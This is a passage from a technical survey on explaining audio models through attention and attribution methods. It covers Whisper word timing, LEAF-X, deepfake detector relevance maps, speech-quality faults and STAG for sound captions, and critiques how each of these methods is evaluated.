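The examples in Aleph Alpha's *Explainability* use negative attributions. In one prompt, "French" contributes most to the completion "cheese". After a small change to the prompt, the completion becomes "pizza" and "French" has the largest negative attribution. The multiplication problem matters here because a user who sees a negative number will take it as evidence against the answer.

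Aleph Alpha also recommends AtMan for catching hallucinations, which are answers that a model has made up. If suppressing the supplied document does not affect the answer, the company takes this as a sign of hallucination. But this result shows only that the model probably answered from memory, and the answer may still be correct. The test can also be misleading when a document states a fact twice. If AtMan suppresses one sentence at a time, both sentences may appear irrelevant even though the model took its answer from them.

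## Speech recognition: which moments of audio support a transcribed word

Each word of a correct transcript was spoken at a particular moment, so researchers can test whether a relevance map points to that moment. Text and photographs lack this check. Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, has an encoder that processes the recording and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time. Sound reaches the decoder only through cross-attention, so the cross-attention weights are the obvious ones to examine.

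### From frames to clock time

Whisper computes its spectrogram from 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, as *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) explains. A convolution then halves the number of frames, so each encoder output frame represents a step of 20 milliseconds. The model handles 30 seconds of audio at a time. According to *DiCoW* (2025), which adapts Whisper to follow one chosen speaker, that makes 3,000 spectrogram frames and 1,500 encoder frames.

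For every token, each cross-attention head spreads its attention over these 1,500 frames. Each frame represents 0.02 seconds, so a peak at frame 210 lies 210 × 0.02 = 4.2 seconds into the recording. Canary-Qwen-2.5B, a recogniser that joins a speech encoder to the language model Qwen, places the audio frames in the same sequence as the text, so the text tokens attend to them without separate cross-attention. NVIDIA's *canary qwen 2.5b* gives the frame length as 80 milliseconds, so a word lasting 0.4 seconds covers five frames, compared with twenty in Whisper.

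Subtitles need a start and end time for each word, but an attention peak marks only one moment. *CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) describes the usual solution, which averages the weights of selected heads into a grid with one row per token and one column per frame. Dynamic time warping then finds the path through the grid with the highest total weight, moving only forwards in both text and time. The frames along a token's row give its start and end. Most Whisper tokens include the space before the word, so the algorithm counts a pause as part of the word that follows. Wagner and colleagues gave every space its own token, left punctuation out of the alignment and trained the model further. On 200 synthetic clips with hand-marked times, F1 rose from 74.7 to 84.7 per cent at a tolerance of 0.2 seconds.

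All of this assumes that frame 210 of the encoder's output still describes the sound at 4.2 seconds, which the training objective does not guarantee. In *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (2024), Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues trained a recogniser with a Conformer encoder, a transformer variant with added convolutions. The encoder reversed the sequence in 12 of 13 training runs, so an attention map would place the first word at the end of the recording. Gradients traced back to the encoder's input still pointed to the right moments, with an average error at word boundaries of 72 milliseconds, compared with 56 for a model that kept the order. Adding a second training objective that forces text and sound to run in the same order prevented the reversal every time. Schmitt and colleagues think reversal is unlikely in an ordinary transformer encoder such as Whisper's, because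 its skip connections run all the way from input to output. Canary-Qwen's encoder is a type of Conformer, so the assumption is worth checking for that model.

### Heads that follow the words

Whisper's medium-sized model has 384 cross-attention heads, but most of them don't help with timing words. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) compared the heads on TIMIT, a set of recordings with phonetic transcriptions. They counted a word as correct if its predicted end fell within 50 milliseconds of the true one. Averaging all heads gave an F1 of 42.4 per cent. Using only the ten heads with the most concentrated weights in each recording gave 80.7 per cent. The best single head, chosen using the correct answers, reached 90.4 per cent. Some of Whisper's heads align words with sound precisely, even though it wasn't trained to do so. By contrast, attention weights in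 models that caption everyday noises can miss the sound altogether.

The lengths of the text tokens and the audio frames both affect the result. Yeh and colleagues fed the decoder its own transcript letter by letter. With Whisper's usual, larger word pieces, the best head reached only 76.0. In Canary-1B, an older relative of Canary-Qwen that also has 80-millisecond frames, the best heads scored 63.8 at a tolerance of 50 milliseconds and 84.1 at 100. Attention in these heads fell close to the right moments, but the frames were too long to locate the words more precisely.

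### How much of the output cross-attention explains

Attention that peaks at the right moment is enough to timestamp a word, but an explanation must also show how much the model relied on the audio at that moment. A recogniser may transcribe "States" after "United" while relying little on the audio.

Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested cross-attention as an explanation in three speech recognisers, two of which also translate between English and Italian. Their reference was SPES, which ignores attention. It blanks random groups of similar spectrogram cells 20,000 times and measures how the probabilities for each token change. Cross-attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers, correlated with the SPES maps at 0.49 to 0.63. Papi and colleagues interpret this to mean that cross-attention captures about half of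 the relevance. That is generous, because the usual measure of shared variation is the square of the correlation, which here is 0.24 to 0.40.

Part of the gap comes from the encoder, which mixes information between frames before the decoder sees them. When Papi and colleagues blanked encoder frames instead of pieces of the recording, the correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. The rest of the gap must have another cause, because cross-attention acts directly on those frames.

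A deletion test on the English model gave similar results. It measured how fast transcription errors increased as the most relevant parts of the input were removed, with 100 as the best possible score. Cross-attention scored 41.2. The SPES maps scored 91.3 at full resolution but only 52.9 after Papi and colleagues reduced them to one value per frame. Much of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from discarding frequency information, which any method that assigns relevance to whole frames must do. However, SPES is too slow to replace cross-attention in practice. It needed about 27 hours to process three hours of English speech. Transcribing the same speech took two and a half minutes and produced the attention weights as a by-product.

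Papi and colleagues also found that averaging attention heads increased the correlation with SPES. In the last layer of the English model, the best single head correlated at 0.517 and the average of all eight heads at 0.588. Yeh and colleagues, however, found that timestamps got worse when they included every head. The two studies used different models, and they also measured different things, since one compared attention with SPES and the other evaluated timestamps. Perhaps a few heads track the position of the word, while the others collect surrounding sound that also influences the prediction. If so, a method that discards diffuse heads will produce better timestamps and possibly worse explanations.

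### How LEAF-X works

LEAF-X, which Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) present in *Listening with Attention*, relies on focused heads. For each token it returns a set of values over the audio frames that sum to one. Its first step is to compute the entropy of each head, a measure of how widely the head spreads its attention. If a_t is the attention weight on frame t and T is the number of frames, then

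H = −Σ a_t · ln a_t

The entropy is zero when all the weight falls on one frame, and reaches its maximum, ln T, when every frame gets the same. LEAF-X converts it into a head weight:

w = (1 − H / ln T)^(1/τ)

The smaller the setting τ, the more strongly the method favours focused heads. Suppose τ is 1 and there are four frames, so the maximum entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Entropy | Head weight |
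|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused head | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.588 | 0.576 |
| Diffuse head | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.366 | 0.015 |
| Plain average | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.175 | | |
| Weighted average | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.06 | | |

The focused head counts about forty times as much as the diffuse one, and the average ends up looking almost exactly like it.

Entropy measures how concentrated the attention is, but not where it falls. A head that puts all its attention on the silence at the start of the recording gets a weight of 1 for every token. Such heads are common enough that Papi and colleagues normalised their attention maps to limit the effect. The formula also gives more weight to heads whose attention spans less than a word. With 1,500 frames, a head that covers the twenty frames of a word evenly gets a weight of 0.59, while one fixed on a single frame gets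 1. The problem of heads fixed on silence may be small for Whisper. Yeh and colleagues scored 80.1 when they selected heads by entropy alone, almost as good as with their own criterion, which also penalises heads that return to the same frame for every token.

LEAF-X next combines the layers with a form of attention rollout. If R_l is the map after layer l, then R_l = Π_l · R_(l−1), where the matrix Π_l describes how attention flows through that layer. Ranjan and colleagues do not specify Π_l exactly. The choice is not obvious, because rollout was designed for self-attention, where each layer works on the previous layer's output, while every cross-attention layer in the decoder reads the same encoder frames. The map also covers only those frames, so it does not account for how the encoder mixes information between them.

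LEAF-X has two optional steps that use the model's output. One, applied before the entropy calculation, multiplies each attention weight by the absolute value of the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that weight. Chefer's method drops negative products at this point, but LEAF-X ignores the sign, so it doesn't distinguish frames that made the word less likely from frames that supported it.

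The other step, which Ranjan and colleagues call causal reweighting, switches off cross-attention in one layer at a time and records how much the loss on the token rises. It weights each layer in proportion to that rise and gives zero weight to layers where switching off cross-attention lowers the loss. If switching off three layers in turn changes the loss by 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The final map is the weighted average of the rollout maps after each layer. Like AtMan, this step intervenes on the model, but it tests layers rather than frames. It also needs up to one extra run per layer for every token, or up to 32 per token for Whisper-large-v3. The gradient step needs one backward pass per token or batch of tokens, and the basic version needs only a single ordinary run.

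### Tests of LEAF-X

Ranjan and colleagues tested LEAF-X on Whisper-large-v3 with LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and on Canary-Qwen-2.5B with TED-LIUM 3, a collection of TED talks. They used five measures. Deletion masks the top-ranked frames and follows the fall in the token's probability. Localisation is the overlap between the top frames and the moment when the speaker said the word, according to alignment software. Sparsity is the share of relevance in the top frames, stability is the similarity of the maps after mild noise or a small shift, and infidelity is the mismatch between the map and the output's response to random changes. These are the results for Whisper:

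| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower) | Stability (higher) | Localisation (higher) | Sparsity (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Chefer's method | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Masking stretches of time | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
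| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The order is almost the same on Canary-Qwen, where LEAF-X scores 0.48 on deletion, SaCo 0.52, raw attention 0.61 and LIME 0.75. LEAF-X and SaCo tie on localisation at 0.70.

Ranjan and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset. The gap of 0.13 between LEAF-X and raw attention therefore has no unit, and the paper's headline figure of 32% better faithfulness is a percentage calculated from numbers with an arbitrary zero. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, but LEAF-X's 0.06 lead over SaCo on deletion is about as large as the estimated variation between runs, 0.03 to 0.07. The direction of the deletion score is also unusual. Its formula measures a drop in log-probability, which should be large for a good explanation,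 so the rescaling presumably reverses it.

The closest rival is SaCo, which *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to grade explanations. SaCo divides an image into groups of pixels by relevance, blanks each group separately and checks whether the groups with higher relevance have more effect. It needs a finished map as input and cannot produce one. Ranjan and colleagues, however, describe it as a gradient-weighted form of rollout, so it is unclear which method produced the scores in that row.

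LEAF-X has a built-in advantage on sparsity, because it selects focused heads and focused maps score higher. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the other measures instead. Localisation measures plausibility, since it checks whether the map matches where the speaker said the word, not which audio the model used. A faithful map for "States" might well be spread out.

The ablations, in which Ranjan and colleagues removed one step at a time on Whisper, are more revealing when set beside raw attention.

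| Version | Deletion | Localisation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Without layer reweighting | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Without gradients | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Without rollout (one layer) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Without entropy weighting | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Without entropy weighting, the other three steps barely improve on raw attention except in stability. Most of the benefit therefore depends on choosing the right heads, which agrees with what Yeh and colleagues found for timestamps. Using only the last half of the layers gives 0.47 on deletion, close to the full method's 0.45. Results change little for τ between 0.5 and 1.5.

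Ranjan and colleagues suggest that auditors treat a diffuse map as a warning that the recogniser may have invented a word. They illustrate this with examples but do not count how often it works. Entropy weighting could hide the warning, because one focused head outweighs many diffuse ones. Their comparison leaves out SPES and AtMan, so it does not show whether LEAF-X closes the gap that Papi and colleagues measured.

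### What deepfake detectors listen to

A classifier gives one label for a whole recording, and no transcript links that label to a moment. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer-based detector that classifies voices as genuine or synthetic. They adapted an image method that, like Chefer's, combines attention weights with their gradients. The detector has no CLS token to read a map from, so the adapted method, GATR, averages the rows of all tokens, giving more weight to tokens with large gradients in the last layer.

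Grinberg and colleagues compared GATR with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a convolutional layer, and with two approximations of SHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. The methods disagreed. For one genuine recording, DeepSHAP highlighted mainly the silences and GradientSHAP the speech, and the disagreement persisted across a whole dataset. To choose between the methods, the researchers replaced 10% to 90% of each recording with noise, starting with either the most or the least relevant moments. The table shows the area under the curve of the detector's equal error rate, the rate at which false alarms and misses are equally frequent. ASVspoof 2019 contains fairly clean recordings, and In-the-Wild contains more realistic ones.

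| Method | ASVspoof, most relevant replaced (higher is better) | ASVspoof, least relevant (lower) | In-the-Wild, most relevant (higher) | In-the-Wild, least relevant (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 32.78 | 26.48 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 42.41 | 18.16 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 39.80 | 23.28 |
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 25.75 | 12.74 |

GATR is the best at finding moments that do not matter, but GradientSHAP scores best on the ordinary deletion test on both datasets, and GATR scores worst on In-the-Wild. In another test, on recordings with fake passages spliced into genuine speech, GradientSHAP assigned more relevance to the genuine parts, while the other three methods assigned more to the fake ones. Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR because it scored best on most of their measures, which is defensible, though a different set of measures could have led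 to a different choice.

They then used GATR to check claims from earlier work on small samples. One study had inspected 100 random recordings for each type of fake and concluded that traces of synthesis may lie in the vowels. This claim held in part. Across all the fakes in ASVspoof, unstressed vowels mattered most, but consonants came second among the speech sounds. On In-the-Wild, all kinds of vowel mattered about equally and consonants mattered least. The claim about the quiet edges of speech, where a voice starts or stops, did not carry over. These edges were the most important part of fake recordings in ASVspoof but the least important part of the speech on In-the-Wild. The detector works much less well on In-the-Wild, with an equal error rate of 10.8% against 0.2% on ASVspoof, so it may be using different cues there.

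For genuine recordings, silence ranked as most important on both datasets. If that is right, someone could mislead the detector by changing or removing the background noise.

### Finding faults in synthetic speech

Listeners can provide the reference for audible faults. *XSQ-AST* (Heritage, Resti and colleagues, 2026) explains a model that rates synthetic speech from 1 to 5 on overall quality, noisiness, discontinuity, colouration (a distorted tone) and loudness. The model's tokens are spectrogram patches, so the relevance maps cover both time and frequency. XSQ-AST adds up the relevance over frequency, smooths it over time and shows it beside the transcript. It can also assign the relevance to individual speech sounds. In one example, it places a discontinuity on the last consonant of a sentence, 4.2 seconds in.

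Forty people marked the faulty passages in 30 clips. The median rank correlation between their combined marks and the maps was −0.02 for raw attention, 0.44 for rollout, 0.38 for attention flow and 0.40 for an adapted Grad-CAM. Smoothing the combined marks can hide disagreement between listeners, so Heritage and colleagues also compared the maps with each person's marks. They calculated the chance that a marked moment has a higher map value than an unmarked one, which would be 0.5 for random values. Raw attention scored 0.50, rollout 0.67, flow 0.63 and Grad-CAM 0.66.

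Raw attention therefore fails here, as it did in Abnar and Zuidema's text experiments, and rollout again improves on it. The gain is modest. In 70% of cases, the highest point of the rollout map fell in the half of the clip that listeners had marked most, compared with about 50% for a random point. The clips were also favourable, because Heritage and colleagues picked them by hand for having faults at particular moments, partly using a measure of how peaked the maps were.

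Different methods did best on different faults. Attention flow reached a correlation of 0.73 for colouration and Grad-CAM reached 0.63 for loudness, but no method exceeded 0.39 for noisiness or 0.36 for discontinuity. The 30 clips were spread over five kinds of rating, so each correlation is based on about six clips, which is too few to recommend one method for each kind of fault.

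## Sound captions: attention weights that miss the sound

An audio language model takes a recording and a written instruction and replies in text. An encoder turns the recording into audio tokens, one for each short slice of time. A language model processes these tokens with the instruction and writes the reply one token at a time. If asked for a caption, it might write "A dog barks while a car passes". An explanation of the word "barks" should identify the stretch of sound that led the model to write it.

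That is harder than finding a word in a transcript. Captions don't have to mention sounds in the order they occurred, and two sounds can overlap. Words like "a" and "while" match no sound. A model may also write "car" because cars are common in street scenes, whether or not the recording contains one.

*What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) compares ten existing methods on this task with its own, STAG (spectro-temporal audio grounding). In speech recognisers, raw attention can time words quite precisely, but here it almost entirely missed the sounds.

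### Ten methods on identical captions

All the methods explained the same captions, written by Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that accepts text, video and sound. The recordings came from four datasets that list when each sound starts and ends. AudioTime has 500 controlled clips with two sounds in sequence, and AudioGrounding has 492 real recordings with several sounds. TACoS has 2,000 longer recordings, and AudioSet-Strong has 14,045 clips.

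Cascone and colleagues matched each caption's words to the dataset's labels and scored only the sounds that matched. They rescaled each relevance map to between 0 and 1, then applied Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates the values into a high group and a low group. The score is the time the marked and true spans share, divided by the total time they cover. If a sound lasts from second 2 to second 5 and the map marks seconds 3 to 7, the spans share two seconds out of five, so the score is 40%.

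The table shows the average overlap in per cent, with a measure of "silence" in the last column.

| Method | AudioTime | AudioGrounding | TACoS | AudioSet-Strong | Silence (AudioTime) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.88 | 2.14 | 1.01 | 2.26 | 99.20 |
| Attention rollout | 3.32 | 6.17 | 3.41 | 6.78 | 93.07 |
| AttnLRP | 5.52 | 4.40 | 2.61 | 4.41 | 98.36 |
| CP-LRP | 6.41 | 4.93 | 2.59 | 4.89 | 97.95 |
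| Rollout weighted by gradients | 17.19 | 9.55 | 5.99 | 6.57 | 96.65 |
| Architectural Surgery | 22.23 | 13.78 | 9.10 | 11.39 | 92.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.36 | 26.07 | 29.54 | 27.04 | 79.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.68 | 29.61 | 30.02 | 31.08 | 79.56 |
| TAM | 42.00 | 27.00 | 24.65 | 23.09 | 85.19 |
| STAG | 54.42 | 42.45 | 40.37 | 38.66 | 89.99 |

Rollout, which clearly beat raw attention on synthetic speech, barely helps here. AttnLRP gave the best deletion results on text and images, but its explanations overlap the right sound by less than 6%. TAM, developed for models that describe images, scores each position for the word being explained, as STAG does. TAM does not use attention weights.

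The tenth method, LayerCAM, scored zero on every dataset because its maps were flat and no position passed the threshold. That zero is partly an artifact of the thresholding. If a sound fills a third of a clip, a map that marks the whole clip overlaps it by 33%. The comparison doesn't include this whole-clip baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of Grad-CAM's 33.68% on AudioTime comes from locating the sound.

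### Silence on function words

The silence measure tests whether function words such as "a" and "the" receive little relevance. For each recording, Cascone and colleagues average the thresholds of the words that name sounds. They then compute the share of time positions at which a function word's map stays below that average.

Attention methods score near 100% because the measure rewards any map that is low almost everywhere. A ten-second recording gives Qwen2.5-Omni 250 audio tokens of 40 milliseconds each. If a function word's map is a single spike, 249 of the 250 positions (99.6%) are low. If the map for "dog" is also a single spike, it overlaps with at most one of the 75 positions (1.3%) in a three-second bark. Raw attention's scores on AudioTime are 99.20% and 1.88%, so many of its maps probably look like this.

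Cascone and colleagues therefore combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. On AudioTime, raw attention scores 3.69, TAM 56.26 and STAG 67.82. The silence measure's premise is reasonable for "a" and "the", but less so for a word like "after", which depends on the order of the sounds in "a bell rings after a dog barks".

### How STAG builds a map

STAG combines a profile over time with a profile over frequency. For the time profile, it uses the matrix that turns a language model's final vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A model normally uses these scores only where it is about to generate a word, but STAG computes them at every audio token, takes the score for the caption word and sets negative scores to zero. A high score for "dog" at second 3 suggests that the vector there contains something related to dogs. *Do Audio-Visual Large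 Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) supports this reading. In the models it covers, the top-scoring words at audio tokens often name the source of the sound, sometimes in Chinese, though this happens mainly in the last five layers.

For the frequency profile, STAG removes one of ten frequency bands from the whole recording and runs the model again with the caption held fixed. The fall in a word's probability is the relevance of that band, and a rise counts as zero. Ten extra runs are enough for all the words in the caption. If g[b] is the relevance of band b and a[t] the word score at audio token t, the map is

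R[b, t] = g[b] · a[t]

STAG then smooths each band over time using a bell curve with a standard deviation of six tokens, or 0.24 seconds, and divides all the maps by the highest value in the caption.

The product of a time profile and a frequency profile cannot represent a sound whose pitch changes. Suppose a siren is low in the first second and high in the next. Both frequency bands and both seconds matter, so the product marks all four combinations, including a high tone in the first second, when the siren was low. Cascone and colleagues acknowledge this limit but point out that STAG can still separate a dog from a lorry that passes at the same moment, because each word has its own frequency profile.

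Removing one band at a time can also miss a sound that spreads over many bands. The model may recognise applause equally well with any one band missing, in which case every g[b] is zero and the map is blank, even if the time profile is clear. AtMan has the same weakness on images when it suppresses a single patch of a panda.

A more basic problem with the time profile as an explanation is that the score for "dog" at an audio token is the same whether or not the model goes on to write "dog". This is because tokens in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, and the audio comes before the caption. The score therefore shows what the model could recognise at that moment, not what it used. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* found a large gap between the two when video and sound contradicted each other. The words read from Qwen2.5-Omni's audio tokens captured 61.4%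 of the sounds, while its captions captured 23%.

### The missing frequency axis

An audio token in Qwen2.5-Omni covers all frequencies, so the other ten methods map only time. STAG's main novelty is its frequency profile, which is useful because sounds that overlap in time may differ in frequency.

However, none of the four datasets says which frequencies a sound occupies, so the overlap score can test only timing. To compute it, Cascone and colleagues collapse each map into a weighted average over the bands, with weights proportional to g[b]². Because the map is a product, the result is

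Σ_b w[b] · g[b] · a[t] = c · a[t], where c = Σ g[b]³ / Σ g[b]²

Here a[t] is the smoothed time profile. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes the constant c, so for a sound named by a single token, the frequency profile affects the overlap score only if it makes the map blank. If several tokens name the sound, as in "dog barking", the frequency profile changes only their relative weight. It has more influence on silence, because c is small for a word whose probability hardly depends on the audio.

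STAG's lead in overlap must therefore come mostly from the time profile, and the component tests support this. The tests started from a TAM-like version. Adding the frequency profile and a new way of collapsing the map raised overlap by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Removing TAM's subtraction of other words' maps added 1.1 to 2.8 points, and replacing TAM's filter with smoothing over time added 6.6 to 9.4 points.

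The evidence for the frequency profile itself consists of a deletion test and examples, such as a synthetic beep that STAG places in the right band.

### Deleting what STAG marks

The deletion test covered 1,025 sounds from 100 recordings per dataset. For each target sound, Cascone and colleagues removed the marked region of time and frequency and measured the change in the log-probability of the words that named the sound. The average change was −0.925, which multiplies the probability by about 0.40. For the other sounds in the same caption, it was −0.562, a factor of about 0.57. The probability of the target fell by at least half in 44.6% of cases. When the model wrote a new caption for the altered recording, it omitted the target 59.5% of the time.

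The regions therefore matter more for the sound they are meant to explain than for the others, but the difference is moderate. The deletions were also large, removing on average 26.0% of the time-frequency plane and 37.3% of the signal's energy. Cascone and colleagues did not report a comparison with deleting random regions of the same energy, which would show how much of the fall comes from damaging the recording. The count of missing sounds is also somewhat inflated, since it includes captions that replace "dog" with "puppy".

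Only STAG went through this test. The ranking of the ten other methods is therefore a ranking of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

### Why attention finds words but not sounds

Qwen2.5-Omni's lack of cross-attention may not explain the poor results on captions. Canary-Qwen has no separate cross-attention either, yet when Ranjan and colleagues tested LEAF-X, raw attention scored almost the same for localisation on Canary-Qwen (0.62) as on Whisper (0.63), which does have cross-attention. These scores are rescaled, so they can't be compared with an overlap of 1.88%.

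In *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026) read the start and end of each word from attention and compared them with hand-marked times in read speech (TIMIT) and spontaneous speech (Buckeye). They give the errors in milliseconds.

| Model | Type of attention | Average error, read speech | Average error, spontaneous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | Cross-attention | 42 ms | 49 ms |
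| Voxtral | Self-attention | 53 ms | 52 ms |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Self-attention | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Canary-Qwen | Self-attention | 131 ms | 211 ms |

Canary-Qwen does worst, and gradients time its words better than attention does (90 versus 99 milliseconds). But Voxtral has the same general design and comes close to Whisper. *DOA* (Papi and Bentivogli, 2026) reports similar success with live translation. It averages attention over all layers and heads in Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen3-Omni, and uses the peak to decide when enough speech has arrived to continue translating. The quality came close to that of translating the complete recording. The design alone therefore does not prevent attention from following sound.

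A stricter standard of precision cannot explain the low scores either. Canary-Qwen's average timing error on spontaneous speech is 0.21 seconds, which would hardly matter for most sounds. If a method placed a three-second bark 0.21 seconds too late, the overlap would still be 87%. The same error on a 0.3-second word would leave an overlap of only 18%.

#### The task

A speech recogniser needs a new piece of the recording for almost every word, in the order the words were spoken. A captioning model can instead gather information about the whole scene before it generates the caption. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, traced this process in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B as it answered multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. They blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens and measured the change in the answer's probability. Audio information moved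 into the question tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the answer. They found no direct flow from the audio to the answer.

If captions work in the same way, the attention from the word "dog" to the audio tokens does not show the main route that audio information takes. In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, Primus and Widmer (2026) report a related pattern in three other models, where information about when a sound occurs gathers in the vectors of the words that name it. Shifting those vectors changed the models' judgements about which sound came first, but did not reliably change the exact times they gave.

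Rollout should in principle follow such indirect routes. Its poor scores suggest that they are not the whole explanation, although rollout has other weaknesses in generative models.

#### Attention on uninformative tokens

Transformers often direct much of their attention to tokens with little content, called attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), typical examples are the first token of a text and background patches in an image. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found sinks among the video tokens of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. At layer 31, attention to video rose sharply and was concentrated on a few tokens, mostly at the start of a frame. When the researchers blocked all attention from text tokens to video and audio tokens from layer 31 onward, accuracy went from 42.24% to 42.52%. An attention map from these layers would therefore show attention that had little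 effect on accuracy.

Sinks also occur in speech recognisers, so their presence alone cannot explain the contrast. In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) found them on the first token and on the markers that open and close the audio. The marker sinks appeared only when the language model was trained further on speech. Discouraging them reduced the word error rate from 12.92% to 11.50% with heavily compressed audio, but only from 2.62% to 2.61% with lightly compressed audio.

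An attention sink outside the audio tokens lowers the attention to all audio tokens together, and rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 undoes this. A sink among the audio tokens distorts the map even after rescaling.

Even informative tokens can attract attention for reasons unrelated to a particular word. Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B different questions about the same spoken passage and compared the quarter of audio tokens that received the most attention. The sets overlapped by 71%, against 14% for random sets, so attention went mostly to the same tokens whatever the question. A simple formula can predict these tokens from the encoder's output, and they were useful, since deleting the predicted top tokens did more damage than deleting others of equal loudness. If captions behave like this, the average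 attention map for "dog" will look much like the one for "car", and neither map will isolate the matching sound.

#### Thresholds and smoothing

The scoring procedure can give a usable attention map a score of zero. For example, a bark might fill 75 of the 250 audio tokens in a ten-second clip. The map's value might be 0.1 during the bark, 1 at a single sink outside it, and 0 everywhere else. Otsu's method would separate the sink from all the other tokens and mark only the sink, so the overlap with the bark would be zero.

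STAG's smoothing would change this result. A bell curve with a standard deviation of six tokens would spread the spike out and lower its peak to about 0.07, while the middle of the bark would stay at 0.1. Otsu's method would then mark the bark and a few tokens around the sink, for an overlap of almost 90%. A much taller spike would survive the smoothing, so smoothing might not fix raw attention on real recordings. But smoothing is part of STAG, and the attention methods apparently didn't use it.

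Studies of speech use more than the raw attention weights. Zeyer and colleagues apply a best-path search like the one Whisper uses to time words, so a stray peak in the weights can't determine the result. They also select the eight best heads using recordings with known word times.

#### Timing in selected heads

Woo, Jeong and Chung (2026), in *When Sounds Turn Heads*, took a similar approach with everyday sounds. They played a model a recording with two sounds, asked about each in turn, and kept the eight heads whose attention shifted most towards the sound they asked about. When they moved a sound to another place in the recording, the attention of these heads moved with it.

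To get a time span from the heads, Woo and colleagues dropped the first two audio tokens and subtracted each head's attention to a silent recording. Like LEAF-X, they gave more weight to focused attention. They also smoothed the map and kept the region with the most attention. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, overlap averaged 54% and 49% on two versions of AudioGrounding. In the comparison by Cascone and colleagues, raw attention reached 2.14% on AudioGrounding and STAG reached 42.45%.

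These figures aren't directly comparable. Woo and colleagues used a larger model, named the sound in a question and tuned their settings on other clips from AudioGrounding. But they also scored a sound as zero if the model failed to report it, while Cascone and colleagues left out sounds that the caption didn't mention. The gap is still large enough to show that 2.14% is not the most that can be recovered from attention. The silence correction is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because leaving it out made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-Omni on household recordings, although it mattered a lot for Qwen2-Audio.

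In *Steering Where to Listen*, Lin and Lee (2026) also recovered timing from attention without selecting heads. They added a vector to the model's internal state to direct the model towards a named sound, then found the stretch of audio where attention rose most. This stretch covered 61% of the true span in Qwen2-Audio and 69% in Audio Flamingo 3, compared with 28% for a random guess. The clips were simple, with three sounds in a row, and they gave the method the sound's duration.

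Cascone and colleagues' choices probably also widened the gap. They adapted ten methods, most of which were not designed for this kind of model, and ran the comparison on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which they chose partly because STAG worked well on it. When related words also count as matches, STAG's own overlap on AudioTime falls from 52% with that model to 17% with Qwen2-Audio-7B. Their table is good evidence that raw attention fails on captions without further processing, but weaker evidence that attention contains no information about the sound.

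However, better processing does not remove the difference between the tasks. Voxtral's attention locates words to within about 50 milliseconds. Woo and colleagues searched the smallest Voxtral model for heads that follow everyday sounds, but guiding the model's answers with those heads was not significantly better than using random heads in any of seven tests.

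## Time series: forecasting with parts of the input masked out

A forecast is usually a number, so an explanation can show how much each part of the input raised or lowered it. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show which parts lowered the forecast. Shapley values can, but calculating them requires running the model with parts of the input missing, and there is no obvious way to leave out part of a time series.

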